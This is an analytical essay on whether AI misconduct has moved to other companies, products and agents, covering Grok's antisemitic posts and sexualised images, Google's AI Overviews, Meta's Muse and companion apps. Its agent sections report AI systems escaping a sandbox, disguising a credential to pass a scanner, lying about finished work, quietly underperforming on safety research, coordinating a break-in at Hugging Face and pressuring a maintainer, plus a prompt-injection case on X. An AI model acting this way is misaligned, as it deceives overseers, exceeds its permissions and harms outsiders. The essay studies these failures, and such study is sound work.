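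Better counting probably explains much of the new attention, but the way people use chatbots has also changed. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. A model with the same faults would have done more damage in 2025 than in 2023 because more people were asking it whether to leave a husband or stop taking a medicine.

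The evidence therefore fits a mixture of old faults, new measurements and riskier use better than an exchange, apart from a few days in April 2025 when a change in the rewards clearly made a model worse. It does not establish that quiet failures have become rarer per conversation since Sydney, because Anthropic's series starts in late 2024 and OpenAI's comparisons go back only to GPT-4o. Researchers could extend both by giving the same personal conversations to models from 2023, some of which are still downloadable, and having one judge grade the old and new replies together. Each conversation would need to run for dozens of turns, with a simulated user who responds to what the model writes, because a model that agrees too readily does most of its harm after the user has started to believe it.

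## Failures at other companies, in other products and in images

Failures can become rare in ChatGPT or Claude and still occur elsewhere. This can happen in two ways, which have different implications for alignment. Displacement means that a failure the leading companies have largely solved returns at a company that takes less care, for instance when a rival's chatbot abuses people in 2025 much as Bing's did in 2023. Expansion means that a new product makes new failures possible, such as undressing people in photographs, which the 2023 Bing chatbot could not do.

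The best evidence of displacement would be that two companies' systems received the same request and only one failed. It would also help to know that the failing company could have used the other's remedy, and that the failure stopped once it did. In a case of expansion, the failure should depend on something the old product couldn't do and begin soon after the new product appears. Careful companies should have some trouble with it too, since nobody has had time to learn how to prevent it.

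Suppose the leading assistants go from 100 hostile outbursts a month to 10. If smaller rivals go from 5 to 95, the total stays at 105 and the problem has only moved to other companies. If the rivals stay at 5 but a new image tool produces 90 abusive pictures a month, the total is still 105, but hostile outbursts have fallen by 86 per cent across the industry. Nobody has figures like these for real products, so one has to judge each case by how it came about.

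Companies that took care may have made real progress even if failures now occur at other companies instead. Failures that spread to new products are harder to reconcile with better model dispositions, at least when the new product contains much the same model as the old one.

### How xAI steered Grok

Grok answers users publicly on X when they tag it in a post. Musk founded xAI partly because he thought other chatbots were too politically correct, but Grok kept giving answers that embarrassed him. In February 2025 it named Musk and Donald Trump as people who deserved the death penalty. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video by a careers charity that also works on AI risk, describes how xAI got into the habit of handling such problems through the system prompt. xAI added an instruction telling Grok not to give such answers, but with a little prodding users still got it to suggest that Trump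 should die.

That same month, users discovered that the prompt now barred Grok from naming Musk or Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI withdrew the change and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt again. For several hours, Grok answered questions about a baseball player's salary, cuts to Medicaid and the renaming of HBO Max with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk often posts about a closely related subject. xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that the change had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, but did not name the person responsible.

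The South Africa replies are weak evidence about Grok's disposition, because Grok was roughly following its instructions. An owner can produce similar behavior in a well-behaved model. In 2024 Anthropic released a demonstration version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the subject, after researchers amplified its internal representation of the bridge. xAI accordingly aimed its remedies at its staff, promising to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and hire a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

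### Sixteen hours in July

If that team was working on the night of 7 July 2025, it missed the next change. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time, an update restored old instructions that xAI had stopped using. According to 80,000 Hours, Grok had until then answered questions about Polish politics neutrally and had not reacted to provocation. By the next morning in Poland, it was abusing a Polish politician in obscene terms.

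Later that day, a fake account with a Jewish-sounding surname celebrated the deaths of white children. Grok cited the surname to explain the post. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler. It then denied the Holocaust, called itself MechaHitler and wrote violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator. Stancil later reported seeing hundreds of posts about himself. xAI switched off Grok's text replies at 3.13 p.m., a little over 16 hours after the update. Poland planned to report the company to the European Commission and Turkey blocked some access to Grok, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

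Several instructions may have contributed. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* reported that, shortly before the episode, xAI had openly told Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased and to favour politically incorrect claims if facts supported them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed an older instruction, which led Grok to mirror the tone and context of the posts it was answering. Matching the tone of a conversation about baseball is harmless, but many of the people tagging Grok that day were trying to make it say something vile.

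xAI and its owner explained the failure differently. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants*. That is a complaint about the model. xAI's own statement, reproduced in *Groks instructies*, put the cause in code "upstream" of the bot and called it independent of the underlying language model. The company removed the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and promised to publish the new prompt.

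xAI was right that nobody had changed the model's parameters that night, but the same fact counts against the model. The ability to write those posts, and a readiness to do so under a fairly mild instruction, must have been there the day before. As far as xAI's explanation goes, the prompt did not order Grok to praise Hitler. It asked Grok to match its surroundings, and the model supplied the rest.

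Some of this susceptibility is deliberate. Companies train models to follow system prompts, and an assistant that ignored them would be useless to a business that wanted it to answer in Spanish or play a villain in a game. A model with a good disposition can therefore behave differently under different instructions, but it should have some ability to recognize when an instruction about tone no longer justifies continuing. Grok showed very little of this ability in July 2025.

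Grok kept some of its training. It praised Hitler when baited, then called him a genocidal monster when someone followed up. It refused at first to write about assaulting Stancil, complied when users made the request hypothetical, and later suggested how to break into his home while adding that rape was a serious crime. Users shared the worst replies, so screenshots made its behaviour look more uniform than it was. If Grok searched X while composing its replies, as 80,000 Hours thinks possible, those screenshots may also have helped reinforce the character.

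Something similar happened a few days later with Grok 4, xAI's next model. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok searched the internet when asked for its surname and found the MechaHitler meme. When asked what it thought about an issue, it searched for the opinions of xAI or Musk to agree with them. Sydney had also got worse when its searches returned articles about its own misconduct. xAI again edited the prompt, telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not to trust outside sources about its own identity. It later added the words "even when asked" to extend the ban on searching in such cases.

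One could test whether the rest of the industry had solved this problem by giving other companies' models the same old instructions and provocative posts that Grok received. If Claude and ChatGPT refused to join in, their cleaner records would be due to their training, but if they also praised Hitler, those records would be due mainly to more careful prompts. The July episode alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because Anthropic and OpenAI had not put their models in Grok's position.

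### Text copied from a profile

Grok's trouble in August 2026 had a simpler cause. Users put accusations against Musk and a call for his assassination in their X profiles, then asked Grok to repeat the profile text. Grok posted it publicly, IBTimes UK reported. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone tries to control a model by planting text for it to read.

Almost any chatbot will copy out a sentence on request, and in a private conversation this would hardly count as a failure, since the user already has the text. But on X the copy appeared under Grok's name, where millions of people could see it without the profile it came from. The failure depended on giving a chatbot a public account, so it is better evidence of chatbots' expansion into new settings than of a bad disposition. A more careful model might still have refused to repeat a call to kill someone.

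IBTimes UK also reported that Grok blamed a prompt-injection glitch. This matches what reporters found, but Grok's explanations of its own behaviour deserve little trust. In July 2025 the web version of Grok first denied writing "Heil Hitler", then blamed a troll exploiting a prompt-injection vulnerability. xAI investigated and instead blamed its own outdated code. A chatbot usually has no special access to the cause of its earlier replies, and it can produce a plausible account whether or not it is true.

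### Google's search summaries

Some products fail at companies whose main assistants have had fairly few scandals, as Google's AI Overviews did. In August 2026 a Reddit user noticed the advice these search summaries gave people who said they were alone with someone from certain groups, and Tangermann and Christian (2026) reproduced the results in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice"*. When they typed "I'm alone with an African", the summary told them to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. It added that being alone with another person was a concern only if they felt threatened, then suggested again that they leave. They got similar advice about people from many countries, including India.

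One possible cause is that the query triggered a safety response meant for pleas for help. Such a plea could begin with "I'm alone with", and a model trained to respond to these pleas will recommend the emergency services. In that case, part of the assistant's training carried over to search but did harm in this situation. If the warning appears for an African and not for a Norwegian or a dentist, the more likely cause is prejudice in the model's training text.

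Google built AI Overviews on a version of Gemini customised for search. If the Gemini chatbot answered a query sensibly and the search summary gave a racist answer, that would be a fairly direct example of good conduct failing to carry over between products. The comparison would be imperfect because the search model has a harder job, since it has to interpret the fragments people type without asking what they mean.

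The failure is harder to excuse because Google's AI Overviews were no longer new. They had already become notorious in May 2024, more than two years earlier, for recommending that people eat rocks.

### Meta and the likenesses of real people

Meta has repeatedly had problems with chatbots and pictures of real people. An earlier Reuters investigation, which The Express Tribune summarised, found chatbots on Meta's platforms that impersonated celebrities without permission. They insisted they were the real people, made sexual advances and suggested meeting in person. Users had made many of them with Meta's tools, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two versions of Taylor Swift.

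In July 2026 Meta introduced Muse Image on Instagram, which let people use photos from public accounts to make AI images. The setting was on by default, so anyone with a public account who objected had to turn it off. Meta withdrew the feature after three days and said it had missed the mark, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*.

Four months later, the news site 404 Media found that Meta's Muse chatbot engaged in explicit role-play as real women and produced images resembling them, even when the women tested it themselves (IBTimes UK, *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women*, 2026). Meta must have known about the risk by November, after the Reuters findings and its own retreat in July. The product being new might explain why Meta missed one weakness, but it is a poor explanation for repeatedly missing closely related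 ones.

The hand-picked list of general-purpose chatbots has no conduct failures for 2026 once Grok is excluded, but it leaves out Muse. If Muse counts as a flagship assistant, the 2026 total without Grok rises from zero to at least one.

### Companion chatbots

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or lover. Sydney's declarations of love were a failure because Roose had opened a search engine and did not want them, but a companion app's customer may be paying for the same words. Some of what looks like misconduct that has moved elsewhere is therefore a product working as its makers intended, although it can still harm the user.

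The best known of these services, Character.AI, lets users talk to characters that other users have created. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters. In late 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations. The ban reduced the risk by removing vulnerable users, so it is not evidence that the characters' behaviour improved.

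Many smaller services have also appeared. Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* counts almost 500 companion apps in the main app stores. One of them, Linky AI, had more than 10 million downloads from Google's store and took in about $700,000 in a month across the Google and Apple stores. It hosted crude imitations of at least a dozen well-known people and advertised artificial girlfriends who could look like "a friend, colleague, or ex". Researchers at the University of Washington and Georgetown University warned that many such apps do too little to stop people from using someone's likeness without consent.

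Some people probably moved to these apps after ChatGPT and Bing became tamer, but displacement may not fully explain the apps' popularity, because Replika and Character.AI were already available before Sydney appeared. Their success shows that people wanted chatbots with strong personalities, which the leading companies had mostly chosen not to offer. A fall in such conversations at Microsoft and a rise at Character.AI could be due to the companies serving different markets as much as to a difference in skill.

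xAI tried to serve both markets. In August 2025 leaked instructions revealed that it had prepared companion characters with extreme personas, including a "crazy conspiracist". OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025) classed them as a hazard, because no harm from the characters had yet come to light. If such a character spreads a conspiracy theory, better training in following instructions will only make it do so more reliably.

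### Millions of altered photographs

Systems that make images, voices and video account for about half of recorded AI incidents, and images have caused scandals even at companies with comparatively well-behaved chatbots. In February 2024, Gemini, which Google had tuned to show a range of people, drew Second World War German soldiers as Black and Asian. Google stopped it from making images of people and admitted that the tuning did not account for requests where a range made no sense.

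Grok's image scandal was far larger and did more direct harm. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then sent Grok's account on X large numbers of photographs of women and children and asked it to remove their clothes or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

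Three groups estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual.

| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 65%, or 3 million in 11 days |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53%, of whom 81% appeared to be women |

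The estimates are closer than the headlines suggest. In AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), women account for 81 per cent of the 53 per cent of images flagged, or about 43 per cent of all images, which is close to the *Times* figure. CCDH also included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. The best cautious estimate is therefore about 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, with a broader total near 3 million.

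CCDH's figure for children, about 23,000, is less certain because it rests on 101 images in the sample. Even if the group classified every image correctly, the true number could by chance be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH also did not examine the original photographs or the requests, as Particle News' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes, so nobody knows how many of the adults had consented. Some users asked for pictures of themselves, as Musk had. But women publicly demanded that X take down pictures of them, and the *Times* found that Grok had altered photographs of both celebrities and ordinary users.

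On 8 January X limited image-making to paying users, which sharply cut the number of images. The following week it said nobody could use Grok's account to picture real people in bikinis or similar clothing. Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still available.

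### The regulators' response

Several governments reacted within days. Some that had blocked Grok lifted their bans after xAI added safeguards (OECD, *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images*, 2026). In a letter, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop creating or helping to create such material (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). On 23 January, a bipartisan group of more than 30 attorneys general demanded further action (Maryland Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*, 2026). Three days later, the European Commission opened a formal case on whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission had already questioned X in September 2025 about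 the antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online.

The slower proceedings have produced few conclusions. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its case on 12 January and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator was still gathering evidence in mid-October and had narrowed its focus to X's duties on illegal content. On 1 December New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that Grok made sexual images of real children living in New Mexico, and says the state accuses the companies of ignoring years of warnings. No court has ruled on those claims.

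Musk held users responsible, warning that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would suffer consequences. In July 2026 xAI sued one such user, as Masnick and Bode reported, while people depicted in the images were suing xAI. The users who asked for the pictures were to blame, but that does not excuse xAI, whose system complied so readily. A rule against undressing strangers in photographs is comparatively easy to enforce, because such requests have few legitimate uses.

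### Neglect and failures to carry over

xAI had access to most of the knowledge it needed. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published their main training methods by the end of 2022, and xAI had enough money and talent to build a leading model within about two years. Other major providers already applied stricter filters to images, as Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk's Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026) noted. When xAI finally acted in January 2026, the bikini pictures on X largely stopped within days. It then left its app and website open, which looks like a choice about how much to restrict the product. The methods evidently worked, at least in part, once the company used them.

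But the methods in this case were probably filters or instructions. A week is very little time to retrain an image system, and a retrained model would presumably have behaved better in the app too. The contrast between xAI and its rivals supports the view that careful companies can prevent many scandals, but it doesn't show that they do so by improving their models.

Owners also disagree about what counts as good behaviour. Musk wanted a chatbot that would offend some people, and xAI wrote instructions to match. A reply that raters at another company would have marked down might have been what xAI asked for. This helps explain why Grok was more likely than its rivals to cause a scandal, though xAI clearly did not intend it to praise Hitler. Grok also replies in public, which makes its failures unusually visible, so its record exaggerates how much worse it behaves than its rivals.

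There is less evidence that good conduct failed to carry over within one careful company. AI Overviews are the best candidate, but Tangermann and Christian did not compare them with Gemini's chat. Meta is a weaker candidate because its chatbots had behaved badly before Muse, so it had no clear record of good conduct to carry over.

| Case | Best classification | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
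| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | Neither, since someone at xAI ordered the replies | Who changed the prompt, and why |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Mainly displacement | Whether rival models would have resisted the same instructions |
| Grok's copied profile text, August 2026 | Expansion | Whether other chatbots with public accounts would do the same |
| Google's AI Overviews, August 2026 | Unclear | Whether the Gemini chatbot gives the same advice |
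| Meta's Muse, 2026 | Displacement in its chats, expansion in its images | How far Meta had tested it for impersonation |
| Companion apps | Mostly a separate market | How many users came from tamer assistants |
| Gemini's images, February 2024 | Expansion | Whether testing on historical subjects would have caught the fault |
| Grok's sexualised images, 2026 | Both | How many people had not consented |

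Grok's images belong under both headings because the failure required both a new capability and a lack of care. Tools for making fake nudes existed before, but people had to seek them out. xAI put one inside a social network, made it available to anyone who could write a reply, and had the results published automatically. Its rivals were also adding image editing to their chatbots, but with stricter filters. The technology made abuse possible on that scale, but xAI's decisions explain much of why it happened on X.

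## Failures when assistants act as agents

The leading companies now also sell the models behind their chatbots as agents, which run code, send emails and use websites on a person's behalf. In 2023 Sydney listed hacking into websites among its dark wishes but had no means of doing it, whereas an agent might. Agents are therefore a demanding test of whether good behaviour carries over to a new product, especially when that product uses the same model as a well-behaved chatbot.

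### Long tasks and real permissions

A chatbot's reply is usually short, and the user reads it before acting on it. An agent may take thousands of steps before anyone looks. If an agent does something unwanted once in every 10,000 steps, a 20-step task has about a 0.2 per cent chance of including such an action, and a 5,000-step task has about a 39 per cent chance, although the model is no worse at any single step.

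The risk per step can also rise during a task, because an agent that gets stuck may try things it would not have tried at the start. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, staff told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model followed the test's public instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Its sandbox, an isolated computer, was meant to block outside access, but after an hour the model found a weakness in it and published the results. Earlier models had given up at that point, so their better record came partly from a lack of persistence, a trait companies are unlikely to want to keep.

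An assistant's permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a user who asked Google's coding agent, Antigravity, to clear a cache. The agent deleted everything on one of the user's drives, including years of photographs. A chatbot that misunderstood the same request would have printed a faulty command, and the user would have had a chance to notice the error before running it.

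Many safeguards check one action at a time, which works poorly for long tasks. In another of OpenAI's examples, a model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and an automated scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential. The model then disguised the credential to get past the scanner, and told the user what it was doing. Each step could look acceptable by itself, but nobody would have approved the whole sequence. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, turned such failures into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews the entire run and can stop it. It also found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to retain instructions kept their behaviour aligned for longer. Sydney's behaviour had also worsened as conversations grew longer, though over dozens of messages rather than days of work.

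People often delegate a long task because they don't want to do or check the work themselves. The agent's report is then most of what they know about the result, so a misleading report can do more damage than a rude one.

### Nearly 700 incidents from posts on X

The largest public collection of misbehaviour by agents comes mostly from screenshots, as many chatbot scandals have. To compile it, Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what developers or users want. They also counted behaviour that was only misaligned or only covert, so an agent that openly ignored an order to stop could qualify.

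They searched X for posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 and narrowed them down in four stages.

| Stage | Method | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Keywords for AI combined with words suggesting scheming or shock, plus an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| First screening | A cheap language model removed irrelevant posts and kept doubtful ones | 183,420 posts |
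| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 rated the evidence from 0 to 9, and posts needed at least 5 | 895 posts |
| Merging | Software and people combined posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening increased 1.7-fold, and posts that generally expressed a negative reaction to AI increased 1.3-fold.

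Many of the cases involve an agent lying about its work. Claude, working as a coding agent, wrote a message approving the release of a website, released the site, and then said the user had sent the message. When a user asked an agent running on the Chinese model Kimi to start Claude Opus, the agent failed and pretended to be Opus for seven hours. For months, Grok told a user about ticket numbers and nonexistent review queues for suggested edits to xAI's online encyclopedia.

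No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used software library, and the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Its owner later shared its instructions, which contained no request for anything like that.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence, minor misconduct or some doubt about the post's credibility. The harm was mostly limited or easy to repair. The worst losses, such as deleted databases, may have happened because agents misunderstood their instructions rather than because they were pursuing their own goals.

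### What could explain the rise

These cases come from people who chose to post them and were not typical users. According to Eastern Eye, software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026. The number of recorded cases could therefore rise simply because posting about misbehaving agents became more popular. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that posts on the subject grew much more slowly than credible incidents, which partly answers this concern. However, they acknowledge that users may also have become better at recognising and documenting such behaviour.

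The use of an AI, Claude, to score the posts is another possible source of error. The researchers compared its scores with those of two human experts on 52 posts. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. That is a good result, but the researchers had picked the posts to include examples of each behaviour, so the test doesn't measure how many false alarms Claude raised among 183,420 mostly worthless posts. If Claude wrongly passed one post in 1,000, about 180 of the 895 posts that passed would be false alarms.

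But a steady error rate of that size would not have created the rise. Duplicates aside, it would have added about 31 false incidents to the first month and 53 to the last, so genuine incidents would still have risen nearly eightfold, from 34 to 266. For false alarms to explain the increase, Claude would have had to become much easier to fool over the five months, perhaps because the screenshots became more convincing.

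Growing use of agents is much harder to rule out. During those months, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all released more capable models, and OpenClaw, a popular free system for running agents, appeared. If agents did five times as much work in March as in October, a fivefold rise in incidents would mean each task was about as safe as before. Comparing incidents with posts doesn't help, because people can hand far more work to agents without writing much more about it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that they can't tell a change in the models' tendencies from an increase in use.

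The posts are more useful for answering the common complaint that laboratory tests are artificial. They describe agents doing ordinary jobs for real users, in situations nobody had built to tempt them. If even a modest share are authentic, agents in public use sometimes deceive people and ignore explicit instructions.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK AI Security Institute funds. The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that most caused no significant harm, but a growing share showed more severe signs of deception.

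The near doubling in July reflects a quiet June. July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, about the same as the 10.0 in the last month of the original study. DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026) reports a record of 11.3 a day for the 30 days to 7 August, only 13 per cent above the level in February and March. If people kept giving agents more work during the spring and summer, the number of incidents per task may even have fallen. But users could also have grown bored of posting about incidents, just as they grew used to odd replies from chatbots.

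### Work that looks finished

Ryan Greenblatt is more concerned about agents that hand in poor work and make it look good than about failures that are easy to notice, such as an agent attacking a programmer in a blog post. Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) draws mainly on long, difficult jobs given to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran its tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed, and the model reported that it had deliberately kept the old code for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it admitted that it hadn't. In another case, an agent set up new computers with a script that reported errors, then told Greenblatt the job was done.

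Greenblatt calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that training causes it. Companies use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results are hard to grade, so the reward depends on how successful the work appears. Suppose an honest report of a half-finished job earns 0.4 points, while a report that makes the job look complete earns 1 point if the grader accepts it and nothing otherwise. Overselling then earns more on average if the grader rejects it less than 60 per cent of the time. A grader can easily check whether a program gives the right answer, but not whether a research project was thorough. The problem should therefore be worst in work that is hard to check, which is where Greenblatt most often encountered it.

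Greenblatt thinks most of the behaviour comes from a collection of habits that worked in training, which would not require the model to be plotting anything. He had not seen Anthropic's models tell a user clear, obviously intentional lies, but a human colleague who worked this way would seem "pathologically dishonest".

Asking a second AI to review the work helped somewhat, but the first agent's write-up sometimes persuaded the reviewer that the job had gone well, even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer what kind of cheating to look for. Greenblatt also made agents complete a checklist before stopping, and some declared it complete when it wasn't.

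One reply is that Greenblatt's work is unusual. Greenblatt agrees that closely supervised, ordinary programming probably causes fewer problems, and heavy users of the same models report very different experiences. Another reply is that the agents may lack ability rather than honesty. This is often hard to rule out, but it doesn't explain well why an agent would admit an omission as soon as someone asks about it.

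Later models improved in some ways. Opus 4.6 left fewer jobs badly unfinished than Opus 4.5, though Greenblatt attributed most of this to its ability to keep more text in view. It also cheated more, perhaps because Greenblatt had started giving it harder tasks. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished. But peralice found Fable 5.2 misdescribing its solutions, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it reported its own actions less accurately than its predecessor did.

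Greenblatt gave about a 70 per cent chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45 per cent chance that they would virtually disappear, on tasks equally difficult for the models of that time. Companies have a strong commercial reason to fix an agent that abandons a customer's software halfway. They have less incentive, and fewer means, to fix the same fault in work on which human experts disagree. Greenblatt expects the fault to persist there, so better scores on programming tasks are weak evidence against the argument.

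### Poor work on safety research

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a failure that fits Greenblatt's theory less well. GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16 per cent under the capabilities framing. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

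A model optimizing only for work that looked good should have behaved much the same under both framings. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed. Some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would give a careful person doubts too, and OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right to openly refuse many of the tasks. A refusal would have let the researchers explain the purpose or give the work to someone else. Instead they received poor results that looked like an honest attempt.

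Greenblatt and the AI lab researcher who replied to the essay agreed that current models did not strategically undermine oversight. Astra's conduct comes closer to doing so than most of what they discussed, though it doesn't show that the model had a long-term plan. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the problem, and a single user would have had little chance of spotting it, because someone who receives one mediocre program can't tell whether the model could have written a better one. The researchers could see the difference only by comparing many results under two descriptions of the work.

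### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these looked for answers outside the test. They got onto the internet, which the test was meant to prevent, and turned a shared piece of company software into a message board. Agents that should have been working separately used it to share discoveries and divide up the work. The 198 unsolved problems made up 93 per cent of those they discussed there.

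The agents eventually ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Most had already cheated to get the answers they needed, but they kept going because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they got them. Many spent days on an attack that could not have raised their scores.

One agent paused after reasoning that its task did not cover attacks on real systems, but continued after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Others read the board and refused to take part. One called the break-in "clearly unethical", and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. Because the agents influenced each other, a test of one agent working alone could not have predicted what the group would do.

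OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off three days later, and on 21 July the company announced that its models were responsible. Anthropic and Meta then said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

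### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

Also in July, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 in a hacking exercise. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The Institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The Institute replayed the scenario to check whether the model had attacked because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when the Institute asked the model separately about such an attack, the model often said it would be harmful. That answer is enough for a chatbot to pass a test of ethical judgement, but an agent also has to act on the judgement during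 a task, when doing so means failing to reach its goal.

Newer Claude models attacked less in the same scenario, but more of their outputs described it as a test, so better training may not explain all of the improvement.

### Test models and public assistants

The evidence about agents comes from systems that differ greatly from one another, and some of them were not available to the public.

| Evidence | Model | Safeguards |
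|---|---|---|
| Posts on X | Mostly products in public use | Generally those that came with the product |
| Greenblatt's essay | Public Claude models on unusually long and hard tasks | Those of the product, plus Greenblatt's own checks |
| Hugging Face break-in | Mainly an internal research model | Reduced for the test |
| UK test | Claude Mythos 5 | Hacking safeguards off and internet access on |

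In a July update to its first account of the break-in, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had never intended to release the main model and had since deactivated it. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, which included copying some private test data into a public dataset. It too was running without the protections used in its public version.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise the systems around it during the hacking exercise. Adding the protections of ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt could make such compromises more than 100 times rarer. The break-in is therefore a poor guide to what ChatGPT will do for an ordinary customer.

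The same result is less encouraging about the model's disposition. Its parameters were identical in both conditions, so good behaviour that depends this heavily on the surrounding software could disappear in a different product. In the model's favour, much of the improvement may have come from the model acting differently once it had clearer instructions. A system prompt works only if the model follows it, whereas a filter can stop even a model that ignores every instruction.

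Tests with reduced safeguards still matter to the public because they can affect people and organizations that had not agreed to take part, such as Hugging Face and the software maintainer. Companies also try out their most capable models internally first, so a serious failure can harm outsiders before a model is released.

### How disclosure raises the count

Within days of the break-in, AI executives were demanding more detail from OpenAI, and the company promised a public technical report (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published the report on 26 August, along with the shorter account. METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation into the models' behaviour the same day.

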